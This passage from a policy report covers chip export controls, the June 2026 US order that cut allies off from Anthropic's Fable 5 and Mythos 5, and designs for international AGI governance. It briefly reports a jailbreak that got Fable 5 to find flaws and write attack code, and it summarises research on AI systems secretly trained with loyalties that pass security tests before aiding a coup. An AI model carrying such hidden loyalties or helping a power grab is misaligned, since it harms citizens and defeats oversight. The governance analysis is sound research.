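China can respond by restricting supplies the allies need. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers comes from China, as do about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. The 5% figure understates the danger because a shortage of one cheap material, such as gallium, can stop production.

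The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls full self-sufficiency unrealistic for the US chip industry. It recommends more varied suppliers, mineral reserves, selective investment in new capacity, and testing alternative suppliers before a crisis. The size of a reserve should depend on how long it would take to replace Chinese supplies. If allied producers could meet 60% of demand and new refineries would take three years to build, the allies would need a reserve of 1.2 years' normal use (0.4 × 3).

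China could also gain leverage by dominating production of older, simpler chips, which cars and weapons still need. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that a surge of Chinese production could put other manufacturers out of business and leave the world dependent on Chinese chips. Controls on the most advanced chipmaking equipment may encourage this surge, because they leave older chips as the easiest kind for China to make more of.

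### China's draft controls on AI technology

In October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreign users who reach them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

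These controls would do little harm to American developers, which already have better models. They would matter more to countries that plan to use Chinese open-weight models as a fallback. Those countries could keep the models they had already downloaded, but might not get new ones. China has a reason to avoid strict licensing, because free downloads have helped it win users abroad.

### Which side is more exposed to a supply shock

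Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Its study used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to trace chips through the economy and model a crisis over Taiwan and a break in trade. This method captures indirect dependence. If a carmaker spends 1% of its budget on chips and 10% on electronics, and the electronics makers spend 30% of theirs on chips, then chips account for 4% of the carmaker's costs (1% + 10% × 30%), four times the direct share.

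The United States may be more vulnerable than China to a shortage of the materials used to make chips, even if China is more vulnerable to a shortage of finished chips. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* found that the United States is disproportionately exposed to foreign suppliers of processed materials, especially in China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the EU. China generally depends less on foreign suppliers, though it relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand.

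A Taiwan crisis would still hurt the allies economically, even though China is more exposed. A major disruption in Taiwan could raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%, according to ITIF (2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that a conflict would threaten the future of the American AI industry. Beijing might also accept larger economic losses than Washington if it expected to achieve an important political goal. The 2.7 ratio therefore gives the allies some bargaining power in a trade dispute but little protection against a war.

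### Smuggling and slow enforcement

Smuggled chips may already account for a third of China's compute. Trade records offer one way to find the smugglers' routes. Nanos and colleagues note that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

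The mismatch includes ordinary servers, so it does not prove smuggling by itself. Prices are a better clue, because servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia are worth about $350,000 to $450,000 on average. This suggests that many contain advanced AI chips. Customs officers could use unusually high prices to choose which shipments to inspect, though smugglers might then declare false values.

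Smuggled memory would help Huawei, but not enough for it to catch up with Nvidia. In one of Epoch AI's scenarios, Huawei smuggles ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Enforcement can fail in Washington as well as among the allies. According to Rhodium Group, US officials delayed action for months against Megaspeed, the Singapore company with about 50,000 missing Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department added it and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted firms only in November 2026. After the new rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four countries in the region. That should disrupt existing routes, but smugglers can move to countries the rule does not cover. The allies could follow them more easily if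 every government recorded the final owner and location of each advanced chip and shared those records.

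## Giving allies dependable access to frontier models

The United States can use export controls against allies as well as China. The best models are all American, so an allied hospital or cyber agency that wants to use one must rely on a company subject to US law. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. Allied users lost access within hours, and the ban lasted 18 days.

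### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could outperform people at finding and exploiting security flaws. Attackers and defenders can both use that skill, so the company offered the model only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. It wanted them to repair critical software before similar models became common. According to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the first partners were mostly American government agencies, companies and banks, although testers at UK AISI also had access.

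Other allies soon asked to join. In May the European Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it wanted something similar from Anthropic, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Thirty members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get Mythos, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. Anthropic told the Commission at the end of May that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

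ENISA then had to negotiate terms, and it was unclear how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European officials used its model. Canada moved faster and gained access in early June, as Rieger (2026) notes in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*.

### The order of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

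Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models kept working.

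*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some organisations kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. The US order interrupted ENISA's access before the agency had started testing.

By June 15 the British prime minister's office was lobbying the White House for an exemption, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*. Britain had a strong case, since UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Washington first relaxed the order on June 26, but only for American organisations.

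### The stated reason and its rivals

The government cited national security, and Anthropic said the letter gave no specifics. Officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code demonstrating an attack.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this did not give Fable customers the full hacking ability of Mythos, which would have been serious. In the company's tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the research also said that it was not meant for attack, according to Ma (2026). If both are right, the order kept very little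 from China that China did not already have.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, collected other explanations:

- The administration may have been punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk".
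- Officials may simply have taken an extreme view of security. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether this or punishment was the motive. He found either hard to square with its willingness to sell advanced chips to China.
- Anthropic may have brought the order on itself by advertising Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. The security researcher Peter Girnus said the company had written "the legal predicate" for the order.

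Punishment alone does not explain these restrictions, because later in June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners. OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's. This difference might reflect the earlier quarrel, and it might also reflect how the companies responded, since Anthropic had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

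Washington's motive affects what allies should do. If it was punishing one company, they could protect themselves by buying from another, but the limits on OpenAI suggest that every American supplier carries the same risk.

### The conditions of release

On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to general sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

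*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the conditions. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised US agencies early access to its most capable models, along with staff and compute for their research.

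Anthropic made all of these promises to the US government, and none of them entitles a foreign customer to a warning or an explanation if the controls return.

The next order could also last longer. In June American customers lost access to the models along with everyone else, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Once developers can do that, the government could cut off only foreigners, and few American businesses would notice.

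### The NATO summit

NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. Access to American models was an obvious subject for them, but an official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cyber security only briefly, according to ChinaTechNews' *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on. She predicted private talks instead.

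The State Department wanted every ally to adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", but its cyber bureau planned to send nobody to the summit. US Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would attend partly to reassure allies that the United States would not alienate them over access. Her reassurance has some value, but a senator cannot stop the Commerce Department from issuing another order.

### Access since July

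Allied governments have regained much of their access since the summer, though often late and on terms that Washington can change. In July the US government began deciding which organisations could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, according to sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and called participation voluntary. Allies also cannot plan around the administration's framework for testing new models, which it finished in August but had not published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

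ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, about three months after Anthropic released it and five months after the company announced the first Mythos. ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By September 10, Glasswing had about 200 members, including NATO.

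OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and gave it to ENISA within about a week. New EU powers may have helped. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to advanced models where necessary, as its vice-president Henna Virkkunen explained in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. But OpenAI had already offered GPT-5.5 in May, before those powers took effect, so its own policy probably mattered more.

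Britain's access to new models was reduced for a time. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). An official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request (cited in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

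Britain is one of America's closest allies, and UK AISI was among the first foreign bodies to test Mythos, but neither fact protected its access in June or September.

### Who can revoke each form of access

Allies can get frontier AI in several ways, which differ in how easily someone else can take it away.

| Form of access | Who can revoke it | How fast | What the ally keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
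| Ordinary purchase | Developer or US government | Hours | Older models, if the order spares them |
| Model hosted on allied soil | Developer or US government | Hours if the developer runs it; months if the host has its own copy, which ages | The building, and perhaps an ageing copy |
| Treaty guarantee | US government | The notice period, or at once under a security exception | A legal claim |
| Government testing before release | Developer or US government | At once | Whatever its testers have learned |
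| Joint defence use | US government | Hours, though probably slower in practice | Trained staff and repaired software |
| Open-weight model | Nobody, once the ally has downloaded it | Never, but the developer can stop publishing new versions | A working copy |

An ally can buy access to the newest public model at little cost through an ordinary purchase, but a contract with a developer does not bind the developer's government. In June, Anthropic could not keep serving its foreign customers even though it wanted to.

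Hosting a model in an allied country keeps it available there if a cable is cut and makes it easier to keep sensitive data at home. Local hosting would not have helped against the June order, which depended on the user's nationality, not on where the chips were. A host is safer only if it holds a copy of the parameters that it can run without the developer. Developers have good reason to refuse this for their best models, since each extra copy is another that a spy could steal.

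A treaty could require Washington to give notice before it cuts off an ally's access. The notice period should be longer than the ally needs to move to another model. Thirty days' notice would be little use to a health service that takes four months to test a replacement. Washington would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, so the treaty's strength would depend on how it defined an emergency. The Pax Silica Declaration offers no such protection.

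Testing a model before release lets a government learn what attackers may soon be able to do, but it does not give the country's companies use of the model. Developers give UK AISI access voluntarily, while the EU's demands have legal force. But the EU law applies to models placed on the EU market, so a developer could avoid it by not selling a model there.

Allies' access to a model for joint defence is harder to revoke if American forces depend on it too. If US and allied staff used the same model to protect a shared NATO network, cutting off the allies would leave part of that network less protected. Merely joining a list of approved users, as ENISA has, creates no such mutual dependence.

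Open-weight models are the only ones an ally can keep even if both the developer and Washington object. The US review of new models covers only closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so it should not delay American open-weight releases. But open models lag the best closed ones by about four months on average, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

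A second American supplier protects an ally against one company's decisions, but not against a US government decision that cuts off both suppliers. Suppose an ally loses access to each of two American models for 18 days a year. If the two losses are unrelated, it will be without both for less than one day a year on average (18 × 18 ÷ 365). If one government decision causes both, it will be without both for all 18 days. To protect against such a decision, the ally needs an open-weight or non-American model.

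### The cost of falling back on an older model

How much an ally loses depends on how difficult its work is. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which trailed GPT-5.5 by 460 points and about eight months, imply that each month of age costs a model about 58 points if progress is steady. Since 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, success rates would fall roughly as follows:

| Best model solves | One month older | Four months older | Eight months older |
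|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (easy task) | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 90% | 87% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% (hard task) | 42% | 22% | 7% |

Switching to a model four months older would hardly affect a clerk who uses AI to summarise letters, but it would affect a security team. Suppose a program has 100 hidden flaws, of which the best model can find 50 and the older model about 22. An attacker with the best model could then exploit at least 28 flaws that defenders using the older model had missed. But if attackers had only the same older model, the defenders would be at no disadvantage. Falling back to an older model is therefore most dangerous when someone has stolen or jailbroken the best one.

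For the wider economy, being ready to switch can matter more than the quality of the fallback. Take again a country with $1 trillion in annual wages, where 20% of workers use AI. If the best model saves those workers 6% of their time, it is worth $12 billion a year, or about $33 million a day. If an older model saves 5%, it is worth about $27 million a day. An 18-day cutoff like the one in June would then cost:

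| Preparation | Loss over 18 days |
|---|---|
| Switches to the older model at once | $99 million |
| Takes five days to switch | $236 million |
| Has no fallback | $592 million |

In this example, removing the five-day delay saves $137 million, while a perfect fallback would save only $99 million for a country that switches immediately. These figures are illustrative, and they understate the harm of a long cutoff, because the ally would also miss each new improvement in the best models.

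In June most customers could easily fall back on Anthropic's other models, which still worked. A broader order would have left them looking for a new supplier at the same time as everyone else. An ally can prepare by running its fallback regularly to see what breaks.

### Importing on negotiated terms

The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should import American AI under long-term agreements rather than try to build their own frontier models. With Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar, he also wrote *An Allied World on the American AI Stack*, a report on how the United States could promote AI exports.

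He argues first that companies with worse AI may lose business to rivals with better AI, and that governments may struggle to handle the legal challenges and regulatory filings that other people's AI produces. Defenders also need models about as good as the attackers'. But middle powers lack the capital, energy and chips to build them. He points out that their most ambitious projects are planned to reach only the capacity that America had a year earlier.

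He describes three risks for importers, each with its own remedy:

- A supplier may raise prices or quietly offer a worse model. Customers can resist if their software lets them change suppliers.
- Suppliers may ration access when compute is short, much as oil exporters can restrict supply. A country cannot stockpile AI, so it should draw on data centres in several places, including some at home.
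- An exporter may cut a country off completely. Against this, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a developer in a dependable allied country, such as Mistral in France, as a shared fallback.

Leicht proposes agreements in which a country supports the building of data centres and a developer, in return, guarantees capacity for the country's government and fair terms for its businesses. OpenAI already has deals with individual countries, but Leicht considers most too small to supply a whole economy. He thinks the technology agreement between Britain and the United States came closest to what is needed, but it stalled.

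Leicht calls a complete cutoff a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's reputation and its companies' foreign business. That is a good reason not to expect Washington to use one as a threat. But in June the government cut its allies off because it was worried about a jailbreak or angry with a company, not because it wanted anything from them. Allies therefore need protection against decisions that have nothing to do with them, and goodwill in Washington can't provide it.

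### The case for national models

The June order strengthened calls for allies to build their own models. Some European lawmakers described American control as a "kill switch", and Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Gomez sells an alternative to American models, so he gains if governments agree. In July *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, a European Commission press release, called for continued investment in "sovereign advanced AI capabilities". It also promised guidance to help European organisations get access to foreign models and, in 2027, a European centre for evaluating them.

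A national model has advantages. Washington cannot switch it off by ordering an American developer to stop serving foreigners. The researchers who build it can also test foreign models and advise the government on what to buy. A buyer with an alternative can bargain harder, even if the alternative is worse.

Leicht's main objection is that national projects fail slowly. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on one will be tempted to keep waiting year after year instead of negotiating for imports. It may also force its own offices and companies to use the weaker product. He mentions French civil servants who start meetings on a domestic video tool that does not work, then switch to a phone call.

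National developers are also less independent than they look. Leicht notes that they keep up partly by distilling leading models. If Washington cut off that access, their existing models would keep running but would probably improve more slowly, just when their country needed them most. They would usually need American chips too.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Leicht accepts the need for a fallback and few governments expect to do without American AI soon. Governments still have to decide how much to spend on a fallback. In the example above, an older model saves a country that would otherwise have nothing about $27 million for each day of a cutoff. If keeping an open-weight model ready costs $100 million a year, it pays for itself after about four days without access in a year.

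A national model is worth its cost only if it improves enough on that cheaper option. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year and closes half the gap between the open-weight model and the best one. Closing half the gap is worth about $2.7 million for each day the country is cut off, so it would have to be cut off all year to break even. If ten similar countries shared the cost equally, each would break even after about 37 days, which favours a joint project over ten national ones. The case for either is stronger if the only good open-weight models are Chinese and a government does not trust them, or if their developers stop publishing them.

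### Terms that would make access more dependable

Allies should import most of their frontier AI, keep an open-weight model ready, and share the cost of any model they build as insurance. Their access agreements have to include the US government as well as the developer, because a developer cannot promise to ignore an export order.

The most useful term of an agreement would exempt the citizens and organisations of named allies from orders aimed at foreigners in general, as Britain requested in June. The US government will want to keep the power to act quickly, because a jailbreak that gave the public access to all of a model's hacking capabilities would be an emergency. The agreement could let it suspend access immediately but require it to restore access after, say, seven days unless it showed its evidence to allied testers. In June, UK AISI could have checked within that time whether weaker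 models really found the same flaws.

Washington has some reason to accept such terms. Leicht warns that if American offers look too risky, middle powers may pursue their own models even at a loss, which would cost American companies sales. The allies can increase the pressure by negotiating together and offering things the United States needs, such as data centre sites with electricity and continued cooperation on chip-making equipment.

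## Sharing control within a democratic coalition

A coalition strong enough to balance China would also have great power over its own members and citizens, and most of that power would belong to the United States. In June 2026 the US government cut its allies off from two frontier models within hours, and five American hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. The allies therefore need ways to stop one government, one company or a few insiders from taking control of the AI meant to protect them all.

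### How AI could help a small group seize power

AI could free a would-be dictator in a democracy, as it could an established autocrat, from needing soldiers and officials to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to power:

- A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to that one person.
- The head of an AI project could secretly train its systems to be loyal to him. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army was using them.
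- A few insiders could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy to themselves, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a company is less likely than a government to succeed alone, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. The danger is probably greatest if a company and a president work together, since the company has the models and the president already commands the army.

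Forethought recommends that AI developers train their models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, check them for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent bodies. It also recommends that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If an army bought the AI for its drones from four independent suppliers instead of one, a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI could compromise about a quarter of the fleet rather than all of it.

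These safeguards are far from complete. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a clean audit does not prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. Good audits also require outsiders to examine a model closely, any of whom could leak it.

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what safeguards would be needed if the US government took over AGI development and ran it as a single project. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. One team would audit the project's safety work, and another would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve the complaint. The project would also prepare for an attempted power grab from within.

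Urgent warnings would go to the board, the executive branch, and the audit and risk teams. Hastings-Woodhouse models these warnings on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that cut the time needed to warn the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Sending warnings to several bodies matters because a fast channel to the president would not help if the president were planning the coup.

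All of this still depends on the president obeying Congress, whose power to constrain the executive weakened in 2025. Allied governments do not take orders from a US president, so giving them some control over the AI could provide another check. But a joint project would put the most powerful AI in one place, whereas competing companies can limit each other's power.

### How Intelsat shared control of satellites

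The United States has shared control of an important technology before. After the Soviet Union put the first person into space in 1961, President John F. Kennedy looked for a quick victory in the space race. His vice president, Lyndon Johnson, recommended landing on the moon and building a global network of communications satellites.

The United States could have built a global satellite communications network alone, as Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). It chose to work with partners to win influence in poorer countries and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose planned system would mainly have served rich countries. Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to develop the network with other countries. In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European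 countries founded Intelsat under an interim agreement.

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, estimated from its international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii also counted, which helped the United States start with 60.1% of the votes. New members could take no more than 17% between them, and MacAskill and Hadshar say this kept the US share from ever falling below 50.5%. (A member with 60.1% that gave up 17% of its votes would have 49.9%, so the initial share was probably nearer 61%.)

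The United States could block any decision, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so some European countries also had to agree. For decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay these decisions, but the United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Japan and Australia. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

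Partners helped pay for the Intelsat satellite system and received service and a return on their investment. They also got free access to the project's inventions and technical data, and could own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. COMSAT (1978) reported that membership had grown from 11 countries to more than 100, and that the price of a call from New York to London had fallen from $12 to $5 or less. COMSAT managed Intelsat, so it was praising its own work, but the growth in membership suggests that other countries found the system useful.

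| Date | US share | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60.1% | Expected use of the satellites |
| 1964 to 1973 | At least 50.5% | Limit on new members' votes |
| From 1973 | At most 40% | Cap in the permanent agreement |
| 1996 | 19%, still the largest | Investment, which followed actual use |

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), which took effect in 1973, replaced the interim terms. It gave every member government one vote in an assembly, where important decisions needed two-thirds of those voting. But on general policy the assembly could only give views and recommendations, while a board based on members' shares supervised daily management.

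The United States accepted a smaller role in Intelsat because it expected its technical lead to shrink. It cared most about early choices, such as which kind of satellite to build, so it traded later influence for a quick agreement and initial control. A country that expects its AI lead to grow has less reason to make that trade. Armed forces could also build their own satellites and leave Intelsat to civilians, whereas a frontier model that can do civilian research can probably help with military research too.

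### MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project

MacAskill adapts this history in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Governments would jointly hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI. They would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen, to get well ahead of any rival. Members would ban other training runs above 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved them and could check that the resulting models would not automate AI research.

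The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. China, the European Union and Taiwan could join later as ordinary members. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. This is a major drawback, because the founders would then lack the country that fabricates and packages most advanced chips.

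| Holder | Share of the project | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it had neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. It would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

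Countries in good standing would split half of the 10% set aside for them equally and the other half by population. If 190 countries qualified and the project made $1 trillion a year, a country with 1% of the world's people would receive about $760 million, which could greatly help a poor country. China, with about 17% of the world's people, would get roughly $9 billion, less than 0.1% of its annual output. The money alone would hardly persuade Beijing to stop building its own frontier models, so the plan relies much more on trade and on promises about sovereignty.

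The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought argues that people will design better institutions with more time and help from advanced AI. But the United States would have enough votes to block any new terms that reduced its share, and the draft has no provision for what happens if members miss the deadline.

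The main idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that allies in an international AGI project need influence over only a few decisions, which makes the project easier for Washington to accept and quicker to run. The series describes most of this work as unfinished research that Forethought does not plan to continue, and MacAskill expects many of the details to be wrong.

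### Who could pass or block a decision

Most decisions in MacAskill's project would need more than half the votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include which company builds the AI, what values and limits it must follow, when to release it, and how to enforce the treaty.

The table shows a hypothetical case in which countries buy all of the 23% on sale, every share carries votes, and the eight smaller founders each hold an equal share of about 1.9%.

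| Countries in favour | Votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five other founders | 61.4% | 6 | Passes | Fails without another 5.3% |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes | Passes, by a third of a percentage point |
| United States and every country outside the founding group | 85% | 1 | Passes | Fails, with too few founders |
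| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails | Fails |

The United States could pass any ordinary decision and block any decision. Four of the eight other founders could together block a major decision, since that would leave at most five founders in favour. If every country outside the founding group voted no, a single smaller founder could also block a major decision, because the remaining founders would have only 65.1% of the votes.

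If companies bought the whole 23% as non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, and would meet the two-thirds requirement alone. The same could happen at the start, before the project had sold these shares. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52%, whoever bought the rest. Even without that change, the rule about six founders would stop the United States from making a major decision alone.

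Forethought recommends fixed votes for a different reason. Advanced AI might let a country increase its population very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens, so votes based on population would reward whichever country did this fastest.

The list of major decisions has two weaknesses that would matter a great deal in a power grab. Enforcement is on the list, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The list also covers when to "deploy" a model, but it is unclear whether that includes using the model inside the project. A small group could do a lot of damage with a model it never released. The treaty should therefore treat internal use as deployment and bar members from voting on their own punishment.

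To guard against coups, MacAskill proposes that the rules for the AI's behaviour prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person, and that changing those rules require the agreement of six founders. A US president who took over the project's management would therefore have no legal way to make its AI personally loyal.

### Bostrom's alternative: foreign shareholders

Bostrom proposes sharing ownership of AI companies internationally instead of creating an international organisation. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies, most likely American, would develop AGI under government safety rules. Individuals, investment funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. According to *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom argues that this is more realistic than a treaty because it uses existing property law and takes less power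 away from AI companies and the US government. It would also spread the profits more widely than a purely American project.

Owning shares does not necessarily bring much control. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. Its founders own 100 that carry ten votes each, and the other 900 carry one vote each. Foreigners who owned 400 of the ordinary shares would receive 40% of the profits but have only 21% of the votes (400 ÷ 1,900). Even a majority stake would not exempt the company from the law, and the June order would have bound Anthropic whoever owned it.

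Critics doubt that the United States can credibly promise never to seize such a company. Bostrom replies that foreigners still buy a lot of American bonds, which suggests they trust the country to keep its financial promises. But repaying a bond costs a government only money, while leaving a company alone could mean giving up control of the most powerful technology. Demand for bonds is therefore weak evidence about what the United States would do with AGI.

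Another critic, Wei Dai, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom answers that governments do not currently tax people for raising that risk, and that punishing them afterwards for following existing incentives might be a mistake. He accepts that his model is compatible with higher taxes, but not with taxes close to 100%.

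### Slow decisions

With China only months behind, a joint project could lose its lead while its members argued. Intelsat's founders needed two years to reach an interim agreement. Negotiations on the permanent one began in 1969 and took another four years. By the 1990s some members thought Intelsat made decisions too slowly for a changing market, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors.

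MacAskill's project would be quicker in daily work, because the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Releasing a model would still require six governments to agree. If they took two months and China was six months behind, each release would use up a third of the lead. Intelsat's 60-day limit would therefore be too long. The founders could instead set a two-week limit, after which fewer of them would need to approve a release.

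Under Bostrom's model, companies would keep making their own decisions. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* estimates that the model would take months to set up, while a treaty organisation would take years. That speed is an advantage against China but gives shareholders and governments less time to notice an abuse.

### Leaks through many members

If each of the nine founders had an independent 5% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 37%. Intelsat gave its partners free access to its technical data, but doing the same with an AI that could help someone build weapons would be reckless.

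MacAskill proposes encrypting the model's parameters and dividing them among the founders, so that at least six must agree before anyone can read them. If each part had the same 5% risk of theft and the thefts were independent, a thief would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting six parts in a year. Real thefts would not be independent, since one spy agency could attack all nine governments in the same way, but stealing six parts would still take much more work.

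Encryption protects a model's parameters better in storage than in use. A data centre usually has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controls the building might then copy them. The founders would therefore need strong security at every site, including protection against the host government.

This is less of a problem in Bostrom's model, because shareholders can vote and receive profits without seeing the AI's parameters. But they would depend on the company and its government to tell them what the AI could do.

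### A leading member that leaves

The United States never formally broke with Intelsat, but in 1984 it authorised private companies to compete with it. A later U.S. Senate report argued that no competitor should keep the advantages of an intergovernmental structure, and that Intelsat should become an ordinary commercial business. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. By then, rich countries had largely stopped supporting the old arrangement because they had other suppliers and the Cold War was over.

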